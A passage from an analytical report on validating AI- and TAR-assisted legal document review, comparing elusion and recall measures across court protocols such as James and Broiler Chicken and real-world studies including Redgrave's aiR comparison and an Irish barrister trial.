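(For the right-hand column, the number allowed is the largest that would turn up no more than 5% of the time if the true rate were exactly 3%. A team that insisted on having the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval below 3% could allow only 55 misses in 2,401.)

The 3% limit in the *James* order probably applies to the elusion rate found in the sample. Twigger says a party must report that rate and confer if it is above 3%, and neither she nor Exterro mentions a confidence level for the limit. If so, a review with a true rate of exactly 3% passes about half the time, and one with a true rate of 3.5% passes about one time in ten. A party that found 72 misses would pass even though the true rate could be as high as 3.8%.

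The stricter reading puts the risk on the producing party. A review with a true rate of 2.5% is within the limit but would fail more than half the time, because its sample would contain more than 58 misses. To pass 93% of the time, the party would need to get its true rate down to about 2%. There's a decent case for either reading. The producing party can reasonably object to redoing work that was good enough. The requesting party can reply that it has no way to check for itself, so it should not have to bear the risk of an unlucky sample. The two sides should agree on a reading before anyone reviews the sample, since 65 misses would pass under one and fail under the other.

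Sample size also matters more under the stricter reading. If only the observed rate counts, a party gains little by reviewing more documents. Nine misses in 300 would pass, although the true rate could be as high as 5.6%. The *James* order largely prevents this by fixing the sample at about 2,401 documents.

### What recall a 3% limit allows

Twigger calls a 3% elusion limit "pretty aggressive" and says courts and lawyers have generally treated recall of 70 to 80% as defensible. In the running example, though, 3% elusion means recall of only 60%.

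The problem gets worse as responsive documents become rarer. The next table uses the same two piles, 10,000 documents flagged and 90,000 cleared, with elusion at exactly 3% each time.

| Richness | Responsive documents | Found | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 7,300 | 2,700 | 73% |
| 6.7% | 6,700 | 4,000 | 2,700 | 60% |
| 4% | 4,000 | 1,300 | 2,700 | 33% |
| 3% | 3,000 | 300 | 2,700 | 10% |

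If only 2% of the collection is responsive, a tool that cleared every document would have an elusion rate of 2% and pass the 3% limit without finding any responsive documents. Collections with low richness, meaning a small share of responsive documents, are common in litigation, and they are also the ones a party is most likely to want AI to read.

The limit can also be strict. Suppose a review flags 50,000 of 100,000 documents, 40,000 of the flagged documents are responsive, and 3% of the other 50,000 are misses. Recall is then about 96%. A party held to the limit might have to do expensive extra work on a review that was already excellent.

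Bat-Leah uses samples to make the same point in ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*. In both of her scenarios, a lawyer reads 383 documents from a cleared pile of 100,000 and finds five misses, so the pile probably contains 400 to 3,000 misses. Recall is between 91% and 99% if the team has found 30,000 responsive documents, but between 57% and 91% if it has found 4,000.

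Her solution is to work backwards from a recall target. If the team has found 4,000 responsive documents and the target is 75%, it can miss at most 4,000 ÷ 0.75 − 4,000, or 1,333. Among 100,000 cleared documents, that is an elusion rate of 1.33%. She then looks for the smallest sample that can show the true rate is below 1.33%, given the rate the team expects to find. If it expects 0.65%, the sample is 1,078 documents, and the audit passes if it finds no more than seven misses. The sample is less than half the size of the one in *James*, and a pass would show that recall is above 75%.

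The same calculation for the example's pile of 90,000 gives a ceiling of 1.48%. In a sample of 2,401, that ceiling allows 35 misses if only the observed rate counts, compared with 72 under the 3% limit. If 95% confidence is required, it allows 25, compared with 58. A party could therefore pass the *James* test with twice as many misses as a 75% recall target would permit.

An elusion limit is attractive because elusion is simple and cheap to measure, and the parties can agree on the limit before they know how many responsive documents there are. They could also agree on a recall target in advance, then convert it into an elusion limit at the end of the review, since the conversion requires the final set of flagged documents. The Future Society/IEEE's *Model Protocol of Electronically Stored Information (ESI)*, a set of 2023 guidelines, treats recall as the most telling measure of a review.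 For steps that only remove documents beforehand, it recommends comparing the number of responsive documents kept with the number excluded. Its default samples of the excluded documents are 6,000 for a search-term filter and 1,200 for a filter based on metadata such as dates. It also notes that when richness is extremely low, there may be no manageable sample size that gives a useful margin of error for recall, in which case the parties will need another kind of evidence.

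If Cerebras uses AI, it has to report recall and richness as well as elusion, so the *James* plaintiffs could object to a recall of, say, 40%. But by these accounts, only the elusion rate triggers the duty to correct, so they would have to persuade Cerebras to act or go back to the judge.

### The cost of reading the sample

At the industry average of 50 to 60 documents an hour, one lawyer would need 40 to 48 hours, or about a week, to read 2,401 documents. Reading 300 would take five or six hours, and reading the 2,995 needed for a 0.1% ceiling would take 50 to 60 hours. Reading all 90,000 cleared documents would take 1,500 to 1,800 hours.

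That speed comes from ordinary first-pass review. An auditor should probably go more slowly, open the original files and look up unfamiliar names, so it would be safer to budget twice the time.

Ahmadia and colleagues note that there is little public information about what review costs. One of the few examples is *Lawson v. Spirit AeroSystems*, in which a Kansas court awarded $398,001.26 for 3,620.9 hours of review by lawyers, or about $110 an hour. At that rate, reviewing the *James* sample would cost roughly $4,400 to $5,300. If a senior lawyer read it at an assumed $500 an hour, it would cost roughly $20,000 to $24,000. Both figures are small compared with the $791,700 that the *Lawson* court recorded as the total cost of handling 322,524 documents.

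Twigger worries that only wealthy parties could afford a protocol like the one in *James*. That is a fair criticism of the whole protocol, which includes logs of every prompt and a three-day deadline for disclosing changes, but the sample is one of the cheaper parts. The sample is a bigger burden in small cases, because the number of documents required hardly falls as the pile shrinks. For a cleared pile of 5,000 documents, the same precision would require reading 1,623, nearly a third. A party in that position might do better to agree to a smaller sample with a wider interval, or to read everything, which would take about 83 to 100 hours.

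## Sampling every pile under the Broiler Chicken protocol

The sample in *James* comes only from documents that the AI excluded, but human reviewers also sometimes reject responsive documents. In January 2018, a federal court in Chicago adopted a protocol in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* that tests for responsive documents missed by either the AI or the reviewers. Lawyers and judges in later cases have treated this protocol as a model.

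### The protocol step by step

Magistrate Judge Jeffrey Gilbert's *Order Regarding Search Methodology for Electronically Stored Information* (2018) set rules for searching the files and checking the results. Maura Grossman, co-author of the opioid study, drafted the rules as special master, an outside expert appointed by the court to manage part of a case. The check begins once the producing party reasonably believes it has found substantially all the responsive documents. The party then divides its collection into three piles and draws a random sample from each.

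| Pile | Documents sampled |
|---|---|
| Identified as responsive, including privileged documents | 500 |
| Read by a person and coded non-responsive | 500 |
| Never read, because TAR excluded them | 2,000 |

A party that used no TAR has no third pile, so it samples 2,500 documents from the second instead. Either way, someone has to reread 3,000 documents, and a review done entirely by people is checked with as large a sample as one that used TAR.

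The party mixes the 3,000 documents together and gives them to a subject-matter expert, a lawyer who knows the document requests and the issues in the case. The order requires a blind review, so the expert isn't told which pile a document came from or how anyone coded it before. An expert who has read the order will still know that 500 of the 3,000 came from the responsive pile. The order doesn't require the expert to be independent, so a party may choose someone who worked on the original review and might remember some of the documents.

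When the expert has finished, the producing party lists all 3,000 documents in a table with the pile each came from and the expert's decision on it. The other side receives the table, the recall estimate, and a copy of every responsive, non-privileged document in the sample that the producing party had not already handed over or marked for production. It doesn't receive the documents the expert coded non-responsive, so it can't tell whether any of them were in fact responsive.

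The two sides then discuss whether the review is substantially complete. If the second and third piles still hold a substantial number of responsive documents that are neither marginal nor duplicates, the review continues, and the party repeats the check as needed. The special master settles disagreements, subject to the court. Gilbert treats recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but depending on what it missed, a party can pass with lower recall or fail despite reaching that range.

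### Forrest's five million documents

The pile that people read and rejected can completely change the result. Douglas Forrest, a consultant at the e-discovery company ILS, shows this with a hypothetical review in ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*. He has advised plaintiffs' lawyers in both of the lawsuits discussed below, and plaintiffs generally want more checking. His hypothetical review uses TAR 2 on five million documents, with samples the same size as Gilbert's.

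| | Coded responsive | Coded non-responsive | Never read | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents in pile | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Documents sampled | 500 | 500 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Responsive in sample | 450 | 200 | 40 | 690 |
| Share responsive | 90% | 40% | 2% | |
| Estimated responsive in pile | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 | 605,000 |

A team that samples only the never-read pile estimates 80,000 misses. If it assumes its reviewers coded everything else correctly, it calculates recall as 250,000 ÷ (250,000 + 80,000), or 76%. With all three samples, recall is 225,000 ÷ 605,000, or 37%.

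Forrest's table wrongly lists totals of 640 responsive documents in the sample and 530,000 in the collection, although his text uses the correct 605,000 for the collection. Both totals would have been right if the middle sample had contained 150 responsive documents, so they may be left over from an earlier draft. Recall would have been 42% with those totals.

This method, stratified estimation, weights each sample by the size of its pile, so each sampled document represents 500 documents in the first pile, 1,500 in the second and 2,000 in the third.

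Nearly all of the drop from 76% to 37% comes from the middle pile, which contains 300,000 responsive documents that reviewers rejected. Correcting only for the 25,000 documents that reviewers wrongly coded responsive would lower the estimate to 74%. Sampling only the never-read documents would miss all 300,000 of the rejected ones.

Forrest's 40% error rate among rejected documents is deliberately extreme. With the other figures unchanged, recall would be 66% if reviewers had wrongly rejected 5% of that pile, and 72% if they had wrongly rejected 1%. So whether the extra sample is worthwhile depends on the reviewers' accuracy, which is unknown until someone checks it. Forrest suggests the error rate could rise if the instructions change partway through, new reviewers replace old ones, or the party adds documents unlike those the instructions were written for. Two studies, described in the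 next section, measured the gap between the two methods on real reviews.

The invented review would also have met the 3% limit in *James*. Its elusion rate is 2% (40 misses in a sample of 2,000), which would be low enough even if the parties demanded 95% confidence that the true rate was below 3%.

### The insulin and Uber disputes

In 2025 Express Scripts, a defendant in *In re Insulin Pricing Litigation*, asked a New Jersey federal court to let it apply the *Broiler Chicken* formulas only to what it called an elusion set, which left out documents that had gone through quality control. The plaintiffs wanted samples from all the documents that had gone through the TAR process. eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* reports that Magistrate Judge Rukhsanah Singh sided with the plaintiffs on this point and ordered Express Scripts to follow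 the *Broiler Chicken* protocol.

Express Scripts argued that the plaintiffs' demands were disproportionate and that the rules let it choose its own method, according to Exterro's *Court Clarifies Flexibility and Transparency in TAR Protocol Disputes*. The argument has some merit, because a lawyer has already given quality-controlled documents a second look and a third may seem wasteful. Singh accepted that the producing party usually knows best how to search its own files, and she was reluctant to impose metrics that the other side had written.

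She objected that Express Scripts still had to show that its check was reasonable and, on a limited record, had not done so. In the passages that ACEDS quotes, she found that the case law and the experts seemed to favour "a statistically sound methodology", and that the company's approach risked "opaque and potentially unreliable recall calculations". The second worry is stronger, because if the team removes quality-controlled documents from the sample, the recall figure leaves out any mistakes that quality control missed, and the other side cannot tell how many there were.

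Cost is a weak argument against sampling every pile when the review is large. Sampling the two piles that people have already read adds 1,000 documents, or 17 to 20 hours of reading at the industry average. In Forrest's example, people read a million documents, which would take 16,700 to 20,000 hours at the same rate.

Express Scripts did better on the other disputed points. Singh let it decide when to stop reviewing, accepted its commitment to aim for recall of 70% or higher, and ruled that it was too early to require disclosure of which pile each sampled document came from. Gilbert's order requires that disclosure. Without it, the plaintiffs can't tell whether the software or a human reviewer missed a document, and the two problems have different remedies.

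The dispute in *In re Uber Technologies*, the passengers' sexual assault litigation, is harder to interpret. Forrest writes that the court also rejected a plan to sample only the never-read documents. *Pretrial Order No. 9* (2024), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, does not support this. Uber had already promised in its own draft to report how many responsive documents in the validation sample came from each of the three piles. Forrest cites a later order, from May 2024, but the docket number he gives belongs to the insulin case.

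The March order settled a dispute over who could check Uber's coding. The plaintiffs wanted their own reviewers to read every non-privileged document in the validation sample without knowing how Uber had coded it, and to log any disagreements for the court to resolve. Uber, whose expert was Grossman, objected that this gave the plaintiffs too much say in its search. The court adopted the plaintiffs' version, which goes further than *Broiler Chicken* because it also lets the plaintiffs examine documents Uber considers irrelevant.

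The plaintiffs also proposed that recall below 80% trigger talks about a remedy. Uber replied that no TAR process was likely to meet that standard. The court kept the trigger but added a caveat similar to Gilbert's: even recall below 70% doesn't necessarily make a review inadequate. Talks could also follow if the never-read sample turned up new or significant documents, whatever the recall.

Courts haven't abandoned elusion testing, the simpler test. Ahmadia and colleagues list two rulings from the same Illinois district, *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt* (2018) and *Deal Genius v. O2COOL* (2023), that describe it as a way to validate a production. They also cite a third, *BCBSM v. Walgreen* (2023), in which the court supplied a worksheet meant to estimate how much a review had missed and how important it was, and to suggest where the process had gone wrong.

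### Why recall is harder to estimate than elusion

Elusion needs only one estimate, but recall depends on the ratio between two. Webber rewrites the recall formula to show this:

Recall = 1 ÷ (1 + missed ÷ found)

In Forrest's example, 40 misses in a sample of 2,000 never-read documents give a 95% interval for elusion of 1.4% to 2.7%. Because the pile contains four million documents, the number of misses could be anywhere from about 57,000 to 108,000. If the team trusts its reviewers' coding, the corresponding range for recall is 70% to 81%, which is more than 11 points wide, compared with 1.3 points for elusion.

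That interval also doesn't come close to 37%. A confidence interval accounts for an unlucky draw from the pile that the team sampled, but not for responsive documents in other piles. A bigger sample of never-read documents would only narrow the interval around the wrong answer. All three samples together give a range of about 35% to 40%.

Small samples can also bias the recall estimate upward. Webber gives an example in which a search retrieves 2,000 documents, half of them relevant, and leaves behind 100,000, of which 3,000 are relevant. True recall is 25%. An auditor reads 100 documents from each pile. If the samples contain the expected numbers of relevant documents, 50 in the first and three in the second, the estimate is correct. If the second sample contains only two, the estimate rises to 33%, and with one it rises to 50%. With none, which happens about 5% of the time, the estimate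 is 100%. Errors in the other direction are much smaller, since four relevant documents lower the estimate only to 20%. Averaged over many samples, the estimate is 31%.

This lopsidedness helps explain why the normal approximation did badly in Webber's tests. In simulated reviews of large collections where 0.3% to 11.5% of documents were relevant, its 95% intervals contained the true recall only 86% of the time. For one team in a 2009 search evaluation, the same method gave an upper limit of 107% for recall.

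The method he recommends uses simulation. A computer draws a plausible number of relevant documents for each pile, given what the sample contained, then calculates recall from those numbers. It repeats this 40,000 times and reports the middle 95% of the results as an interval. The intervals were accurate in all his tests, but they averaged 28 percentage points wide on the legal-style collections, compared with 5 points on a broader mix of collections where relevant documents were more common. A party that reports 75% recall from a modest sample may therefore be unable to rule out 60%.

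This assumes the expert makes no mistakes. Webber warns that even a few false positives can badly inflate the estimate when relevant documents are rare. If the expert wrongly marked 1% of the irrelevant never-read documents in Forrest's example as responsive, that would inflate the estimate by about 39,000 misses, when the true number is 80,000.

### Dividing the sample

Webber also examined how to divide a fixed-size sample between the documents a search retrieved and those it left behind. Drawing 20% of the sample from the retrieved documents and 80% from the rest produced close to the narrowest recall interval in the cases he tried, though it made precision harder to estimate. Under Gilbert's order, one sixth of the sample comes from documents coded responsive and five sixths from the other two piles, which is close to Webber's split.

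The best way to divide those five sixths depends on how accurate the reviewers are. A larger pile needs more of the sample. So does a pile whose rate of responsive documents is closer to 50%, because its result varies more from one draw to the next. If the reviewers in Forrest's example had wrongly rejected 5% of the documents in the middle pile, the best division of 3,000 documents for estimating recall would be roughly 150 coded responsive, 650 coded non-responsive and 2,200 never read. At his original 40%, it would be about 360, 1,050 and 1,590. The order takes 500 documents from the middle pile, which is about right if the reviewers are careful but too few if they are bad.

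A team doesn't know these rates in advance, but it could first read a few hundred documents from each pile and use the results to decide how to divide the rest of the sample. It should then fix the final sample sizes, since Webber notes that stopping as soon as the interval looks narrow enough can bias the estimate.

Sampling each pile separately gives a more precise estimate of recall than drawing one sample from the whole collection. A simple random sample of 3,000 from Forrest's five million documents would contain about 150 that reviewers had coded responsive, and the interval for recall would be about 32% to 42%. Separate samples make that interval roughly half as wide for the same amount of reading.

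### What belongs in the sampling frame

In July 2026, the parties in a different Uber case, *Federal Trade Commission v. Uber*, argued over the sampling frame, the list from which a sample is drawn. Uber's reviewers had found about 10% of the documents responsive. Uber attributed the low rate to broad search terms, and the FTC attributed it to reviewers reading its requests too narrowly. According to eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026), Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson said nobody could settle the question without data, and ordered Uber to hand over a random sample of 300 non-privileged documents that its reviewers had coded non-responsive.

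Uber wanted to draw the 300 documents from the output of its TAR model. The FTC asked for the initial seed set, the first documents that people had coded to train the model, and Hixson agreed, partly because Uber could produce that sample before its production deadline. The seed set was a sensible choice for checking whether the reviewers had misunderstood the requests from the start. But it can't be used to measure the recall of the finished review, because it leaves out every later coding decision and every document that nobody read. The sample also isn't blind, because the FTC knows that Uber rejected all 300 documents.

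The list for an audit of a whole review should begin with everything the party collected, and the team should be able to account for every document on it. Some exclusions are harmless. Gilbert's order lets a party drop exact duplicates, known system files and earlier emails whose full text appears in a later one. Three other groups are easy to leave out by accident and can contain many misses.

The first is whatever the search terms excluded. The three piles in *Broiler Chicken* contain only the documents that remained after keyword filtering, and the protocol assumes that somebody has already shown the filtering to be adequate. Elsewhere, the order partly fills this gap by letting the requesting side name a limited number of people whose email should go to the TAR software without a keyword filter. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California went further in the passenger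 case. Over Uber's objection, it told the parties to work out how to establish end-to-end recall, which also accounts for relevant documents that the search terms excluded.

Unreadable files are the second group. Gilbert's order requires a party to disclose files it still can't open at the end of discovery, for example because of encryption, but doesn't require anyone to sample them. The Uber order covers a wider set, including images, video and some spreadsheets, for which text searching is fundamentally ineffective. The party must review the files of these types that it reasonably believes to be responsive, without using text-based software to narrow them down.

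Files like these need their own sample. Suppose the running example of 100,000 documents had another 2,000 unreadable files, 10% of them responsive. A random sample of 500 from the 92,000 cleared and unreadable documents would include about 11 unreadable files, of which probably only one would be responsive. A separate sample of 200 unreadable files would include about 20 responsive ones, enough to show that the team has a problem. The lawyer may need a password or special software to open some of the originals.

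Human overrides are the third. If reviewers read what a generative tool flagged and reject part of it, the rejected documents are equivalent to Gilbert's second pile. A team that divides documents only into flagged and cleared may sample neither the rejected documents nor the reviewers' decisions. In the running example, the AI flags 4,000 responsive documents and misses 900. Suppose reviewers then keep 3,000 of the 4,000 and reject the other 1,000 along with all the false alarms. A sample of the AI's cleared pile still shows elusion of 1%, and the team calculates recall as 3,000 ÷ 3,900, or 77%. The correct figure is 3,000 ÷ 4,900, or 61%. A sample of 500 from the 7,000 rejected documents would contain about 71 responsive ones.

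### How losses multiply across stages

Each stage of a review can lose only documents that got through the stage before, so the recall rates multiply. ACEDS gives an example from Forrest in which search terms find 50% of the responsive documents and TAR then finds 70% of those, for a combined recall of 35%. Both stages might look tolerable if a party reported them separately, and a party that reported only the second could truthfully claim 70%.

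The same thing happens in the running example once all its stages are included. Suppose again that search terms had first removed another 200,000 documents, 1,000 of them responsive.

| Stage | Responsive documents going in | Still there afterwards | Recall of the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search terms | 5,900 | 4,900 | 83% |
| AI review | 4,900 | 4,000 | 82% |
| Human review of flagged documents | 4,000 | 3,000 | 75% |
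| Whole process | 5,900 | 3,000 | 51% |

No single stage here looks disastrous, but the other side would receive barely half of the documents it was entitled to. Three stages with equal recall would each need about 91% to reach 75% overall.

Multiplying the rates works only if each one describes the documents that reached that stage. A vendor's test of its software on another collection can't supply the software's rate. Neither can a test run before the search terms were applied, because responsive documents that contain the agreed keywords may well be easier for the software to recognise than those that don't.

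For reviews that combine several methods, Ahmadia and colleagues recommend avoiding the multiplication by drawing one sample across the full corpus and checking what became of each responsive document in it. This is simple and hard to manipulate, but few of the sampled documents will be responsive. In the example just given, 3,000 documents drawn from all 300,000 would include about 59 responsive ones, 30 of which the process had kept, and recall could be anywhere from about 37% to 64%. If the team instead sampled about 100 of the documents its reviewers kept, 280 they rejected, 1,020 the AI cleared and 1,600 the search terms removed, the range would shrink to roughly 43% to 59%, and the team would also learn which stage was losing the most.

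### When the cleared pile is enough

If the AI makes every final decision on responsiveness, there is no pile of documents that human reviewers rejected. Every responsive document that reached the tool and didn't go to the other side is in the cleared pile (or on the privilege log), so a sample of the cleared pile is enough to estimate how many the AI missed. The review LinkedIn described in *Schulte* is close to this, though the documents its search strings excluded would need a separate sample.

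The condition is easy to break. A team may start with the AI in charge and later have lawyers remove a batch of flagged documents that look irrelevant. If the batch is small, a second lawyer can reread all of it. Otherwise the team has to sample it as another pile.

Even when the condition holds, a team that wants recall still has to estimate precision. In the running example, assuming all 10,000 flagged documents were responsive would give recall of 92% instead of 82%. Adding 500 flagged documents to the sample would take 8 to 10 more hours of reading, but the lawyer could no longer assume that the AI had cleared every document in the stack.

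## Two studies that compared the checks on real reviews

Forrest's drop from 76% to 37% came from hypothetical figures. Two studies have run both kinds of check on real reviews. The first check samples only the documents nobody read, and the second is a blind sample that also covers the documents people read. In each study's worst case, the first check gave a recall figure at least 36 percentage points higher than the second did.

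*Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* is a 2024 study by O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues. *Generative AI for Complex Document Review* is a working paper that the law firm Redgrave LLP published in June 2026. Cormack and Grossman used its documents for the analysis described in the first section.

### The Redgrave comparison

The documents came from Mallinckrodt, a generic opioid maker that went bankrupt. Kurtzman (2022) reported in *Opioid Industry Archive Releases 1.4M Documents from Leading Opioid Maker* that two universities had put 1.4 million of the company's documents online for anyone to read. Redgrave used 45,004 of them.

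The test for responsiveness was deliberately hard. In *Results Are In*, Keeling, the paper's lead author and a co-managing partner of Redgrave, explains that a document had to contain evidence that someone had complied with, broken or recklessly disregarded federal requirements, and that mentioning opioids or sales wasn't enough.

Two separate reviews then covered the same documents. In one, aiR applied the test, and in the other, 24 people worked with Relativity Active Learning, a TAR 2 tool. A review company supplied these people, and according to Cimplifi's *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026), they didn't know they were part of a study.

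Finally, a subject-matter expert read a random sample of 1,000 documents blind and coded 73 as responsive. Cameron, an analyst at Legal IT Insider and the study's most detailed critic, adds in *Gen AI TAR* that the authors counted close calls against the AI.

| | aiR | Active-learning review |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 88% (78% to 94%) | 64% (52% to 75%) |
| Elusion | 1% (0.5% to 2.2%) | 3% (1.9% to 4.3%) |
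| Precision | 29% (23% to 36%) | 39% (30% to 48%) |
| Time | 18 hours | 1,123 hours |

The ranges in brackets are 95% Clopper-Pearson intervals, calculated from counts worked back from the published percentages. For example, 88% recall is 64 of the 73 responsive documents, and 64% is 47 of them. The recall ranges are wide because they are based on only those 73 documents, but they don't overlap, so aiR's lead is unlikely to be due to sampling luck. Across the whole collection, aiR would have missed about 400 responsive documents and the active-learning review about 1,200.

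The elusion figures look much closer together than the recall figures. The active-learning review missed more than a third of the responsive documents, yet its elusion rate (26 misses among about 880 documents) would have narrowly met the 3% limit in *James*.

aiR's lower precision means more reading later on. If a team read everything that each review had flagged, it would read about 9,900 documents after aiR and 5,400 after the active-learning review. At 50 to 60 documents an hour, the difference is 75 to 90 hours, which is small next to the 1,105 hours saved. But the team would have to be careful about what it did with those documents. As the first section explained, recall fell to 59.5% when first-pass reviewers could overrule aiR. A firm that lets people reject flagged documents therefore shouldn't advertise 88%.

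The comparison may have favoured aiR. The archive has been public since 2022, so the training data for the language model behind aiR may have included some of these documents. It would not have included the expert's answers, though, so this probably made little difference.

### How one review scored both 100% and 64%

The active-learning review's own quality check reported 100% recall, but the expert's blind sample put recall at 64%.

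The difference comes from what happens to a document after someone reads it. The software ranked the documents and passed them to the reviewers, who coded each one as responsive or not. It then trained on their answers, right or wrong. If a reviewer wrongly rejected a responsive document, that document was left out of the set to be handed over, and the software learned to rank similar documents lower.

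The quality check sampled only the documents that nobody had read when the review stopped (the "discard pile") and found no responsive ones. The software therefore estimated that the review had missed nothing and had found 100% of the responsive documents. The sample could not include documents that a reviewer had wrongly rejected, because those had already been read. The expert's sample came from the whole collection, so it did include such documents.

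The authors say that the two figures "are not contradictory; they answer different questions", in a passage that Forrest quotes for ACEDS. They say 100% is accurate for the discard pile, while 64% describes the combined work of the reviewers, the vendor's quality control and the calibration process. Both samples can be accurate, but 100% was wrong as a figure for the recall of the whole review. A lawyer who gave it as that figure in a letter to the other side would have made a false statement, even if innocently.

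Luck can't plausibly explain most of the gap, although the chance of drawing a clean sample depends on the sizes of the pile and the sample. Suppose the discard pile contained 20,000 documents and the team sampled 300. If all 1,200 or so misses had been in that pile, the sample would have contained about 18 of them. Even a reader who overlooked a third of the responsive documents would have noticed about 12. Most of the misses must therefore have been among the documents that reviewers had rejected, as the authors say.

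Some responsive documents could still have been in the discard pile. Finding none in a sample of 300 would be consistent with up to about 200 among 20,000. There could be more if the people who checked the sample misunderstood the legal test in the same way as the original reviewers. Sorting the 26 misses in the expert's sample by pile would show how many the reviewers had rejected and how many nobody had read.

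Cameron thinks this is the study's most important result. A team correctly used a standard, court-accepted method and still certified a poor review as nearly perfect. He concludes that a check has to cover the people and the software together. According to the study, the 64% reflects this team and set-up, and is not a verdict on active learning in general.

aiR's review could not have gone wrong in this particular way, provided that nobody overruled its labels, because every document it missed was in its cleared pile.

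### Did the AI correct the expert or persuade him?

After the blind review, the expert re-reviewed 151 documents that he had coded non-responsive but aiR had flagged. This time he could see aiR's reasons and the passages it had cited. He changed ten of them to responsive. Cameron reports that the expert also moved six to "borderline", which leaves 135 unchanged.

Keeling treats the ten as responsive documents that the expert had overlooked and then found with aiR's help. He points out that the expert kept his original decision in most cases and so was not just deferring to the software.

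Cameron objects that no second expert checked the ten changes, so the study cannot show whether aiR's reasons were good or merely persuasive. People tend to examine something less carefully when it looks polished (automation bias), and aiR's reasons were fluent and came with citations. He also objects that the test ran in only one direction, because nobody checked whether aiR's reasons could persuade the expert to change his mind about documents he had coded responsive. If they could have done so just as easily, the ten changes would be much weaker evidence that the expert had been wrong.

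Keeling's interpretation seems more likely for at least some of the ten. The legal test was difficult, responsive documents were rare, and a reader can easily miss a relevant paragraph that a citation would point to. The 135 unchanged answers also count against the idea that the expert would accept any well-written argument. But they don't show that all ten changes were right, because a persuasive explanation might sway the expert only on close calls.

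Neither study considers whether an ordinary second reading would have changed any decisions. O'Halloran and colleagues cite research in which reviewers, regardless of expertise, disagreed with their own earlier decisions on the same documents. The expert might have changed his decision on some of the ten documents without seeing the AI's reasons. Redgrave could have tested this by giving him half of the 151 documents with the reasons and half without.

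Cameron calculates that the expert's blind reading missed at least 10 of 83 responsive documents, or about 12%. This is a minimum only if all ten changes were correct, and he doubts that they were. If they were, aiR's recall would rise slightly, to 74 out of 83, or 89%. The active-learning review's recall would be between 57% and 69%, depending on how many of the ten its reviewers had coded responsive, so aiR has the higher recall with or without the changes.

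The documents that nobody reread could matter more. The sample contained about 770 documents that the expert and aiR had both considered non-responsive. If even 1% of these were responsive, aiR would have missed about eight more documents, and its recall would be about 81%. Rereading only the documents that aiR had flagged could uncover the expert's mistakes, but not any that aiR had also made. The next section covers ways to correct for an auditor's errors.

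Still, a legal team could usefully copy Redgrave's order of steps. The expert recorded all his blind answers before he saw any of aiR's reasons, so his later changes could not affect the main results. An audit team that wants a second look should keep both sets of answers and calculate recall from the blind ones. The second look should also include documents that the auditor coded responsive and the AI cleared. Cameron's proposal for a future study adds a second, independent expert to decide which changes were corrections.

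### The earlier comparison in Ireland

The 2024 study came out of a lawsuit over the accounts of a failed insurance company, with about $1 billion at stake. The plaintiff's side had collected more than 300 million documents. The researchers tested two TAR tools on 169,000 of them, using ten experienced barristers. The barristers were paid their commercial rates and knew the case would depend on their coding.

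The team grouped 55 document requests into ten topics. The barristers reviewed each topic once with a continuous active learning tool developed by Grossman and Cormack, and once with a leading provider's tool. The provider is unnamed in the paper, but Forrest says it was clearly Relativity. Five topics started on one tool and five on the other, with a gap before the repeat, so that the barristers' memories would not consistently favour the same tool. The team planned to stop each review after three consecutive batches of 200 documents in which fewer than 5% were relevant.

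The researchers checked the provider's tool in two ways. In the elusion test, which the provider recommended, the original barristers read a random sample of the documents that nobody had reviewed, and the team calculated recall assuming that all the earlier coding was correct. An independent reviewer then read the same sample.

The other check was a stratified sample of up to 5,600 documents per topic, similar to the one in *Broiler Chicken*. It included documents the barristers had accepted, documents they had rejected and documents neither tool had shown them. An independent reviewer read the sample without knowing how anyone had coded it. The paper calls this a "Confusion test", after the confusion matrix, a table of right and wrong answers like the one in the first section.

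The team finished both checks for six topics. These are the recall figures for the provider's tool:

| Topic | Blind stratified sample | Elusion test, original barristers | Elusion test, independent reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Insurance reserves | 65% | 94% | 94% |
| 3. Claims handling | 69% | 89% | 98% |
| 4. Underwriting and pricing | 54% | 40% | 54% |
| 5. The defendant's audit work | 24% | 40% | 32% |
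| 7. Dealings with a related company | 42% | 67% | 93% |
| 9. Financing and guarantees | 55% | 91% | 40% |

The original barristers' elusion test gave a higher figure than the blind sample on five of the six topics, by 16 to 36 points. Forrest lists these five but omits topic 4, where the elusion test was 14 points lower. The test therefore erred in both directions, although it usually made the review look better than it was.

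The reviews themselves provide some support for the blind sample. On topic 1, the barristers found about 19,300 relevant documents with Grossman and Cormack's tool, but only about 13,200 with the provider's. If the first number is roughly right, the provider's recall was at most about 68%, which is consistent with the blind sample's estimate of 65% but not with the elusion test's 94%.

O'Halloran and colleagues blame the elusion test's errors partly on bias. The barristers who had done the review also read the elusion sample, and they had a reason not to find relevant documents in it because they knew it wasn't supposed to contain any. This is a sensible worry, but the last column of the table doesn't support it very well. Across all ten topics, the independent reviewer found fewer misses than the original barristers on six, more on three and about the same number on one. On the six topics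 in the table, the independent reviewer's elusion figures were still too high by an average of 17 points, compared with 19 for the original barristers.

Using a new reader, then, did not fix the test. The missing piles are a better explanation, because the elusion test left out everything that the barristers had read and rejected, whoever read the sample. (The independent reviewer presumably knew that the elusion sample contained only unread documents, so these results show the effect of independence and not of blindness.)

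Topic 9 shows how much measured recall can depend on who reads the documents. For the same documents, recall was 91% based on the original barrister's answers and 40% based on the independent reviewer's. In a sample of 2,395, which the paper describes as typical, the barrister would have found about two relevant documents and the reviewer about two dozen. Those 22 or so disagreements would have been less than 1% of the sample.

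The paper also argues that an elusion sample is too small a part of a large collection to be much use. This is wrong as a general objection, because the size of the pile hardly affects the sample's precision. The difficulty is that relevant documents are rare, so a few decisions can change the recall estimate a lot. The blind sample has the same weakness, although it includes more of the piles where relevant documents are common.

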